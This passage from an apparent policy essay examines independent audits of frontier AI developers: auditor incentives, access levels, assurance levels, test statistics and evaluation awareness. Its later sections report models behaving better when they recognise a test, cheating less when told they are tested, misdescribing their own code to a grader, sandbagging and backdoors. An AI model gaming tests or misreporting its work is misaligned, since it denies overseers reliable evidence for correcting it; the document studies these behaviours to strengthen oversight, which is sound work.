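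*Payment by insurers* appeals to people who distrust both companies and regulators. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely the accident is. This idea has worked before. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to an association that entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a brewery explosion in 1865. The Institute for Law and AI wants to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their judgment of the danger.

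Insurers can estimate the risk of boiler explosions because these are frequent and independent of one another, but frontier AI accidents are neither. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI from their policies. It also notes that they lack data on the frequency and size of losses, and calls for a federal backstop for catastrophes that the private market couldn't absorb. An insurer also has little reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit, or about harm for which nobody can sue. And because insurers compete for clients, they might pick lenient auditors to win business. Having insurers pay for audits therefore looks most promising for everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and least promising for the disasters that worry governments most.

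None of these models has had a real trial in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one, but they want progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026, before the present arrangement becomes too established to change. Until then, a developer that commissions its own audit can at least pay in full at the start and sign a multi-year contract that it cannot cancel because of the findings. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies also required upfront payment.

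### Rules for auditors that developers still hire

*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They reduce the temptation to go easy on a former or future employer. They also shrink the pool of auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that builds them. Many also own shares in those companies, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company under audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical work. A firm could evade these limits by putting an outsider's name on work that a former employee led. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally should make that less attractive.

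*Rotation* forces a company to change auditors after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie favor it, and three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it in financial auditing, without success. Each new auditor lacks the old one's knowledge of the company. The more serious objection is that the new auditor also wants to please the client. Gujarat had a three-year limit throughout the period when auditors were inventing readings, so rotation isn't enough if the company still chooses the auditor.

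*Disclosure of funding* is the easiest remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Readers can then give less weight to a report from a firm that gets 60% of its income from the company it examined. But they have no way to tell how much less, and disclosure barely changes the auditor's incentives.

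Financial auditing sometimes treats a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. These limits would be difficult to meet in AI because there may not be enough frontier developers willing to buy an audit. If all its clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15% of its fees, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or audit firms that also serve other kinds of clients.

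### Liability and accreditation

*Auditor liability* means that people who relied on a careless audit can sue the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be strict that can outweigh the fear of displeasing the client. But audit firms are tiny compared with developers, and one lawsuit over a major accident could bankrupt a firm that had earned a few hundred thousand dollars from the job. Sensible firms might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where audits are most useful. An auditor also risks a lawsuit from the developer if an honest report hurts the developer's share price.

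Brundage and colleagues propose a limited legal protection, or *safe harbor*, for auditors who follow established good practice. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit covered. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, suggests that professional bodies require auditors to carry indemnity insurance, once insurers are willing to sell it. Protecting auditors from liability for honest mistakes, but not for negligence, seems right, though courts can't apply that rule until the profession agrees on good practice.

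Governments should be more careful about giving developers legal protection for passing an audit. The more a pass is worth, the more a developer gains from finding a lenient auditor. Anthropic (2026) proposes that compliance with federal AI rules should not by itself protect a company from claims under state law.

*Accreditation* means that a recognized body checks whether auditors are competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, including what their auditors must know about AI. It helps weed out certifiers that know little about AI. But a firm could meet it without being able to tell whether a model can help build a weapon, because the certificates it governs don't cover that ability. The client also still chooses and pays the certifier.

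Brundage and colleagues want something closer to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to set standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and discipline them. An AI version could withdraw an auditor's credentials. SB 813, a California bill that failed in 2026, listed reasonable grounds for doing so: ignoring standards, misrepresenting facts in a report, having impaired independence, keeping poor records, and behaving in ways that cast doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence.

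Accreditation takes time and money, which established firms can spare more easily than new ones. An accrediting body that writes its rules too early may also lock in poor methods, and the industry could come to dominate the body. Brundage and colleagues would give many of its board seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint members. They would also let people without credentials do limited technical work, so that academics could help. The record in Gujarat suggests putting most of the money into inspections. Auditors there all had certificates, and the regulator could already strike them off, but it rarely had evidence of misconduct.

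### Too few auditors

Each of these remedies would be easier with more auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Auditors of ordinary computer security are more plentiful, though fewer of them know how to protect model weights or test a model against manipulation.

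A single audit can use up much of this capacity. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few firms have that range of expertise. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report. They also want to train university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

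Industry groups use the shortage as an argument against compulsory audits. In a letter opposing another California bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but they are right that there are few auditors and no settled professional rules. That doesn't mean governments should wait, because hardly anyone will train as an AI auditor if there is no work. A duty that starts with the few largest developers and expands on a published schedule would create demand without forcing companies to hire whoever is available. If the duty expands faster than the supply of auditors, they will do less thorough work.

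### Private auditors or government testers

The Center for Democracy and Technology lists several competing plans for who should audit AI developers: a market of private verifiers, a single independent or semi-independent body, a government agency that approves models before release, and outside assessors stationed inside the companies.

Supporters of private auditors argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, can't match industry salaries, and write rules that soon go out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the market model, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments set the safety outcomes and license competing organizations to verify them. Developers would opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity.

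Competition is the weakest part of this argument, because it rewards auditors for giving buyers what they want. In Gujarat, strong competition among auditors pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even there, but this wasn't enough to keep audits accurate across the market. A market of AI verifiers would work much better if the developer were not the buyer.

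Government testers don't need a developer's repeat business, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which private firms mostly can't. Britain spends £66 million a year on its institute. But a government body isn't fully independent either if it relies on developers' cooperation and politicians' favor. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the American testing center works through voluntary agreements with developers, and that the current administration reorganized it.

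Gujarat's High Court created the private audits because people thought government inspections had failed. The same economists tested more frequent government inspections alongside the audit experiment. A summary of their research grant on Grantome, a funding database, reports only modest improvements at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

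Assessors can learn much more about a company by working inside it, and American regulators already place them at large banks and nuclear plants. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing assessors inside frontier developers. Chiodo told Krywko that such auditors would go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticize people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Moving assessors to another company every year or two would help, and would cost less than replacing the whole audit firm.

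The most promising arrangement is probably the one Gujarat ended up with, in which private auditors do most of the auditing and a public body assigns them, sets their pay and has others check a sample of their reports. Government testers could then concentrate on areas where they have an advantage, such as biological weapons. This would still need a law that gives the public body power over developers as well as auditors, because a developer that can refuse its assigned auditor still has control over who audits it.

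## Access to information and levels of assurance

Even an auditor that the developer can't dismiss needs the developer's evidence. The developer owns the models, records and computers, and it can limit what a strict auditor finds by withholding any of them. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what evidence the auditor had access to.

### What an auditor can learn from the model

With *black-box access*, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads the answers. Customers can do this too, but a developer can give an auditor more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count several extras as black-box access. These include versions of the model from partway through training, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, the ability to switch off filters, and a "helpful-only" version that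 hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests. If the public model doesn't explain how to break into a network, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing, but testing the helpful-only version usually shows which.

Black-box testing still finds only what the auditor thinks to ask about. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular phrase sets off, and an auditor who never types the phrase won't see it. Charnock and colleagues say that black-box methods have also been unreliable for finding jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

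With *gray-box access*, the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of agreeing to a dangerous request. An auditor who sees only the answers could ask thousands of times and get only refusals, while one who sees the probabilities of the first few words can estimate that chance from a handful of requests. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples the auditor picks, as gray-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training only suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

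With *white-box access*, the auditor can examine and alter everything inside the model. For example, the auditor can look for internal activity that accompanies lying and check whether the same activity appears when the model outputs a statement that it is harmless. Methods like this can reveal dangerous abilities that questioning misses.

Giving an auditor deeper access also increases the risk of theft, because a model's internals can reveal how the developer designed it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the auditor analyze them through a controlled interface.

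An audit contract should list exactly what the auditor will get, because people use labels such as "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. Charnock and colleagues classify the model's written reasoning as black-box evidence, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as gray-box. Brundage and colleagues also put custom fine-tuning in an "outside-the-box" category, along with training data and company documents.

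Auditors need time to use their access. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer evaluations also have a drawback, because the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the auditor tests something different from what the public gets.

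### What an auditor can learn from the company

An auditor needs access to company records and staff to find out who approved a model's release, what warnings they had read, and whether the company is running another model that the auditor hasn't heard of. Even white-box access to the model won't provide this information.

*Decision records* include release checklists, board minutes, approval emails and messages in which staff raised concerns. Their dates are often the most useful part. If a safety policy requires testing before a release is approved, and a manager approved the release on Monday but the test results are from the following Wednesday, the company broke its policy even if the model passed.

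*Compute records* show which projects used the company's chips. A developer with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its disclosed projects account for 8.1 million, the remaining 900,000 might have gone to idle time and repairs, or to training a secret model on 10,000 chips for the whole quarter. Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically difficult, and expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to rely on the company's own statements about its compute use.

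An *incident log* lists outages, security breaches and failures of safeguards. The auditor can compare it with customers' complaints and reports from outside researchers. A log may be empty because nothing went wrong or because nobody was checking for incidents.

*Staff interviews* help the auditor check whether people follow the written procedures. It makes sense to ask the manager responsible for a procedure and the engineers who carry it out the same questions separately. Brundage and colleagues also suggest informal conversations, sitting in on meetings, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor watches staff take one case from start to finish.

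The company could edit or withhold most of this evidence, so auditors also need *whistleblower channels* that employees can use without fear of retaliation. An employee who knows that colleagues reran a test until the model passed can tell the auditor where to look. Such reports can be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat them as leads to check. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

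### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of evidence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident readers can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
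|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with extras | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | White-box, plus checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

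The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-2 and above assumed investment in the necessary methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year.

The claim "our safeguards were active in every public release this quarter" can show how the levels differ. The auditor and the developer first have to agree which safeguards count, what a release is, and whether "active" allows for brief failures. Suppose the safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, and the developer made twelve releases between July and September. On one weekend in August, the filter on one release failed for six hours and let everything through, so the claim is false, at least if read strictly.

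An *AAL-1* audit covers a single system. The auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to get past the safeguards, reads documents from the developer and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the developer's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, differences between the documents and what staff actually do, undisclosed systems, or deliberate concealment. The auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

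To check the claim, an AAL-1 auditor could send forbidden requests to one current release, with the filter on and then off. If the filter makes a clear difference, it works on that release today. For the other eleven releases, and for all of August, the auditor has only the developer's signed statement, so the auditor would miss the failure unless somebody mentioned it.

At *AAL-2*, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads release checklists and incident records, and interviews staff from several departments. It looks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also compares statistical patterns in the answers of the public model and the tested model to confirm that they are the same. These methods can catch negligence, cherry-picked results, basic security failures and, in the areas examined,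 policies that staff don't follow. They can miss problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

An AAL-2 auditor might pick four of the twelve releases at random and examine their logs for the quarter, which gives a one-in-three chance of including the release that failed. The auditor is much more likely to find the failure if engineers noticed and recorded it, since the auditor will read the incident log and talk to the engineers. If nobody wrote it down and the release isn't in the sample, the auditor will probably accept a false claim.

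At *AAL-3*, the lead auditor stays for years, may examine any system or decision, and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. Monitoring software tracks changes in how models behave and how the company uses its chips. The auditor should be able to detect most concealment, large undisclosed training runs, and changes that make earlier findings out of date, but could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as collusion among several parties or tampering with the monitoring software. Developers could not pay for these audits themselves.

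If the auditor had its monitoring in place by July, it would learn of the August failure almost immediately. It could also compare the compute records with the list of releases to check for an unlisted thirteenth release.

An *AAL-4* auditor assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Several teams, chosen independently, inspect sites at short notice. Chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they have run, and specialists destroy a few of them to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. The auditor should be able to find even fairly small secret training runs and copies of a model without its safeguards. The remaining risks are a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.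 In the example, an AAL-4 auditor should discover the August failure even if the company tried to delete it from the logs.

Even then, the audit would say nothing about internal models, which aren't public releases, or about whether the filters block the right things.

The lists of what each level can detect are predictions. For example, nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit catches cherry-picked results. A developer's board could test the predictions by planting a few known faults and seeing which auditors find them.

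### Progress since January 2026

AAL-2 audits were forecast to be feasible by mid-2026. No auditor appears to have published one under that label by early December, although there may be private ones. The forecast may still have been right, because an audit can be feasible without any developer agreeing to it.

Some parts of an AAL-2 audit have been carried out separately. For a review published in March, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a news digest, describes a later METR investigation that included six days on OpenAI's premises. By agreement, the investigation did not cover how the behavior in question had arisen in training. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Access to internal documents and work on site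 are progress, but an AAL-2 audit would also need months of gray-box access, repeated tests and interviews across the company.

Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 looks very unlikely. It requires white-box access to every model a developer has, and the most advanced public trial of secure testing in 2026 involved a lightweight model on a single chip.

### Protecting confidential information

That trial, in August, was meant to protect both sides of an evaluation. If evaluators send their questions to a developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on them. If the developer sends its model to the evaluators, somebody could steal it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind avoided both risks with a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be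 able to read. Both sides approve the software in advance, then put in the encrypted model and the encrypted questions, so the evaluators never see the weights and Google never sees the questions.

AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a 2026 pilot. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software. The 2026 pilot was therefore the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

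The project still required trust in Google. According to MINT Research's summary of the project's technical report, the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence of what had run. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code reviews. The enclave made black-box testing safer, but the evaluators still saw only the model's answers. They published no safety score.

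Simpler methods often work for documents. Auditors can read sensitive papers in a room at the developer's office, or on a laptop that the developer supplies and monitors. Both methods keep the papers off the auditor's own computers, where they could be stolen. But the developer may be able to see which files interest the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the auditor's tests.

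Restricting who sees what also helps. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. METR (2026) similarly sorts information internally into six levels of confidentiality, and only the staff evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

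METR's confidentiality rules require staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information alone, except in official communications. This is sensible for an organization that works with several competing companies, but it prevents some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely to the public about what they know.

Finally, an auditor can write a full report for the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, and publish a shorter version. Redactions could hide embarrassing findings as easily as dangerous details, so an auditor who has read the full text should say publicly whether they are reasonable. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report had a section on what Anthropic removed. Every redacted report should have this safeguard, which takes little extra work.

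### How much access is enough

Developers set out their position in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the industry body's members. It lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing its safety claims with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and should first show they can keep it safe. Developers would protect training data and weights, and decide when and how deeply to involve assessors.

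The Forum also says that outside assessments complement internal safety work and can't replace it. Its report explicitly excludes broader auditing and checks on legal compliance, so it would be unfair to treat it as the industry's response to AAL-2. It is still the closest available document to a shared statement of what developers are willing to offer.

AI developers have practical reasons to be cautious about giving outside auditors access. Supervising an outside team takes up staff time and may delay a release. Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. OpenAI says that in one case it asked assessors to review its methods instead of running their own tests, because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside major AI labs.

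Auditors can also have security problems. METR (2026) reported two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a credential for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks before METR stopped them. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, including a tool with a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data, some of it sensitive and not supposed to be there. An independent security researcher told METR about the flaw. METR believes the attackers didn't find it and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. In August, OpenAI (2026) said models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Some tests of this kind deliberately use models with weaker safeguards.

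Auditors say their access is too limited to support the conclusions people want from them. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, wrote in January that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a model was trained. The deepest access they knew of outside government consisted of testing through an interface, some written reasoning, a helpful-only model, a few documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Evaluators also faced low usage limits and models that changed during testing.

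Apollo Research wants access to the training process too. In a July 2026 proposal that MINT Research summarizes, it argues that partway through training, a model may show signs of deceiving its developers and then learn to hide those signs, so tests of the finished model would come too late. Outsiders would test intermediate versions, examine training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo says this could happen alongside training without delaying a release. It intends to do this work itself, so it would benefit if developers agreed.

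The security incidents are a better argument for stronger protection than for withholding information. If auditors read decision logs at the developer's office, the logs can't leak from the auditors' own servers, and reading them doesn't involve running a model with weak safeguards. The Forum itself points out in its report that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. That supports giving auditors logs, interviews and a chance to repeat tests.

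"Minimum necessary" access is a good rule for protecting secrets, and Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar. The disagreement is over who decides what is necessary. The Forum suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough for some independent tests. Those might be enough to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but they can't establish that filters worked on twelve releases for three months. The developer and the auditor should therefore agree on the claim and the assurance level first, then use those to work out what the auditor has to see. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation when the two sides can't agree. If mediation fails, the auditor should withhold a clean conclusion and publish a general description of what it asked for and didn't get.

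## What test results can and cannot show

Even with good access, an auditor has to decide how much the evidence proves. Part of that judgment involves simple arithmetic, which readers of the audit can check themselves.

### How much 3,000 clean tests prove

If an auditor gives a chatbot 3,000 requests typical of everyday use and none of the answers is dangerous, the chatbot may never give dangerous answers, or it may give them so rarely that none came up in the test.

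If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is always about 3/*n*, except in very small samples. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

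A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it would mean a million dangerous answers in a billion uses.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

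Auditors usually need software to grade this many answers, and if the software misses one dangerous answer in five, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If an audit also reports on twenty unrelated types of failure, each with its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident that all twenty bounds are right, the auditor needs about twice as many tests of each type.

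### How much 60 clean records prove

The same arithmetic applies to company records. Suppose 5% of a developer's release decisions broke its own rules, and an auditor reads 60 decision records at random. The chance that none of the 60 shows a violation is 0.95 to the power 60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor would very likely find at least one. If only 1% of the decisions broke the rules, the auditor would find no violations 55% of the time, and would need to read about 300 records to reduce that chance to 5%.

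These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every breach. An auditor who spots only half of them would miss a 5% problem 22% of the time.

Random samples are also likely to miss rare, serious events. If a manager overruled a warning about a dangerous model once in 1,000 decisions, a sample of 60 decisions would miss it 94% of the time. The auditor should therefore read every record about the riskiest releases and sample only the rest.

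### When the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are *independent*, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another, but AI tests often aren't. For example, an auditor can easily get 3,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and having software reword each one 30 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the auditor really has only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. The rewordings will probably make some difference, so the right figure is somewhere between 0.1% and 3%. An auditor should report the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of tests.

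The bound also assumes that the tests are representative of real use. Suppose 2% of real use consists of long tasks in which the model operates other software, and the auditor tested only short conversations. The model could fail at all of those long tasks without affecting the test results, so the bound on its overall failure rate would be about 2.1%. OpenAI says that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It reports that when it built tests from failures it had seen in long tasks, improving the results on those tests also made the model safer in use.

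Another OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, proposes testing new models on real conversations from a recent release, with identifying details removed. This should make tests much more representative of actual use. But people may use a more capable model for new purposes, which old conversations won't include. An outside auditor would also depend on the developer to supply a fair sample.

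Attackers are a harder problem because they don't send typical requests. They search for wording that makes the model fail, and once somebody finds it, thousands of others can copy it. A failure rate from everyday use therefore doesn't predict how well the model will resist attacks.

The records also have to be representative. A developer could give the auditor an incomplete list to choose from, or its staff could make the worst decisions in unrecorded conversations. The auditor can also skew the sample by choosing records for convenience. Suppose the company has twenty teams of equal size, and one team commits all the breaches. If the auditor saves time by taking all 60 records from three randomly chosen teams, the chance of missing the problem rises from 4.6% to 85%.

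### Abilities the tester fails to draw out

More tests won't help if the tester is using the model badly. Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*, and the results depend on the tester's instructions, tools, time and skill. A model that fails at a hacking task may succeed with better software, a hint about how to begin, or more attempts.

An auditor's report that a model failed every attempt at an attack can be true and still be poor evidence that the model is harmless. If the model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, an auditor who makes twenty attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who makes a hundred has an 87% chance of at least one.

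A single success proves that a model has an ability, but failures show only that the testers couldn't elicit it. Brundage and colleagues say elicitation should be good enough to reveal a model's true abilities, and that auditors should test safeguards under strong attack. They also want audits to keep including loosely structured attempts to break the model, because standard tests can miss new kinds of weakness.

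Auditors can't be certain they have found everything a model can do, so they should report how much effort they made, including the hours spent, the number of attempts per task, the tools available and whether they gave the model extra training. They should also report whether scores were still rising when time ran out. If they were, the final score probably understates the model's ability.

### Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing

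A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and that its tasks resemble real conditions. For example, a multiple-choice exam about viruses measures what a model knows, but an auditor may want to know whether the model can help a beginner in a laboratory. A model with a high score could give useless practical help, or it could be good at diagnosing a failed experiment despite a low score. Adding more questions would make the score more precise, but the exam still would not measure practical help.

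Scores also mislead when a model has seen the questions in training. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive "canary" data in private tests, so that auditors can later check whether a developer trained on those tests. They also want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions or the model's answers without permission.

Grading can go wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes reading test runs that the grading software had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The grader at first seemed to be making mistakes because the model's explanations sounded honest, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. An auditor who read only the explanations would have wrongly overruled the grader.

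Someone may run a test repeatedly and report only the best result. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Brundage and colleagues recommend *pre-registration*, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and passing score before seeing any results. This works only if the auditor also reports every run.

### Models that recognize a test

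*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in real use can pass tests it should fail, no matter how many the auditor runs.

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

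A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior tests, evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

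The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an older model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures measure different things in different tests, so they don't form a trend. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic.

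The evidence is mixed on how models change their behavior when they think they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that this has already affected the results of some behavioral tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when told that it was in a test, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single test environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if Fable 5.2 also cheated 34% of the time in real use, an auditor who measured 7% would detect only about a fifth of the cheating.

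Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made a large one. Correct and false descriptions pushed the scores in opposite directions, and the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had some of the largest gaps. The result suggests that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. That is convenient for OpenAI, which published the result, so an auditor should ask to see the records of real use behind it.

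A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Krywko reported in September that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, had found that frontier models adapt their answers to who they think the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

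A cautious auditor could recalculate the bound using only the tests in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. If the model wrote that it might be in a test in 96% of 3,000 clean runs, 120 runs would remain, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. The new bound may be too high, since suspicion doesn't always change behavior, or too low, since the model could have recognized some of the 120 tests without writing anything down.

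Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model recognized the test, but bad behavior deserves more weight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating it as important evidence of a problem even when the model said in its reasoning that the situation was simulated. This seems right, because a model that does harm whenever it thinks a situation is simulated will eventually mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

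Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so auditors need to test for new dangers before release and sample real use afterwards to check whether the tests were accurate.

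### Wording the conclusion

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 requests at random from a month of real questions about computer security, gives them to a new model and finds no answer that would help an attacker. The evidence does not support this conclusion:

> Our independent audit confirmed that the model is safe and does not help with cyberattacks.

It does support this one:

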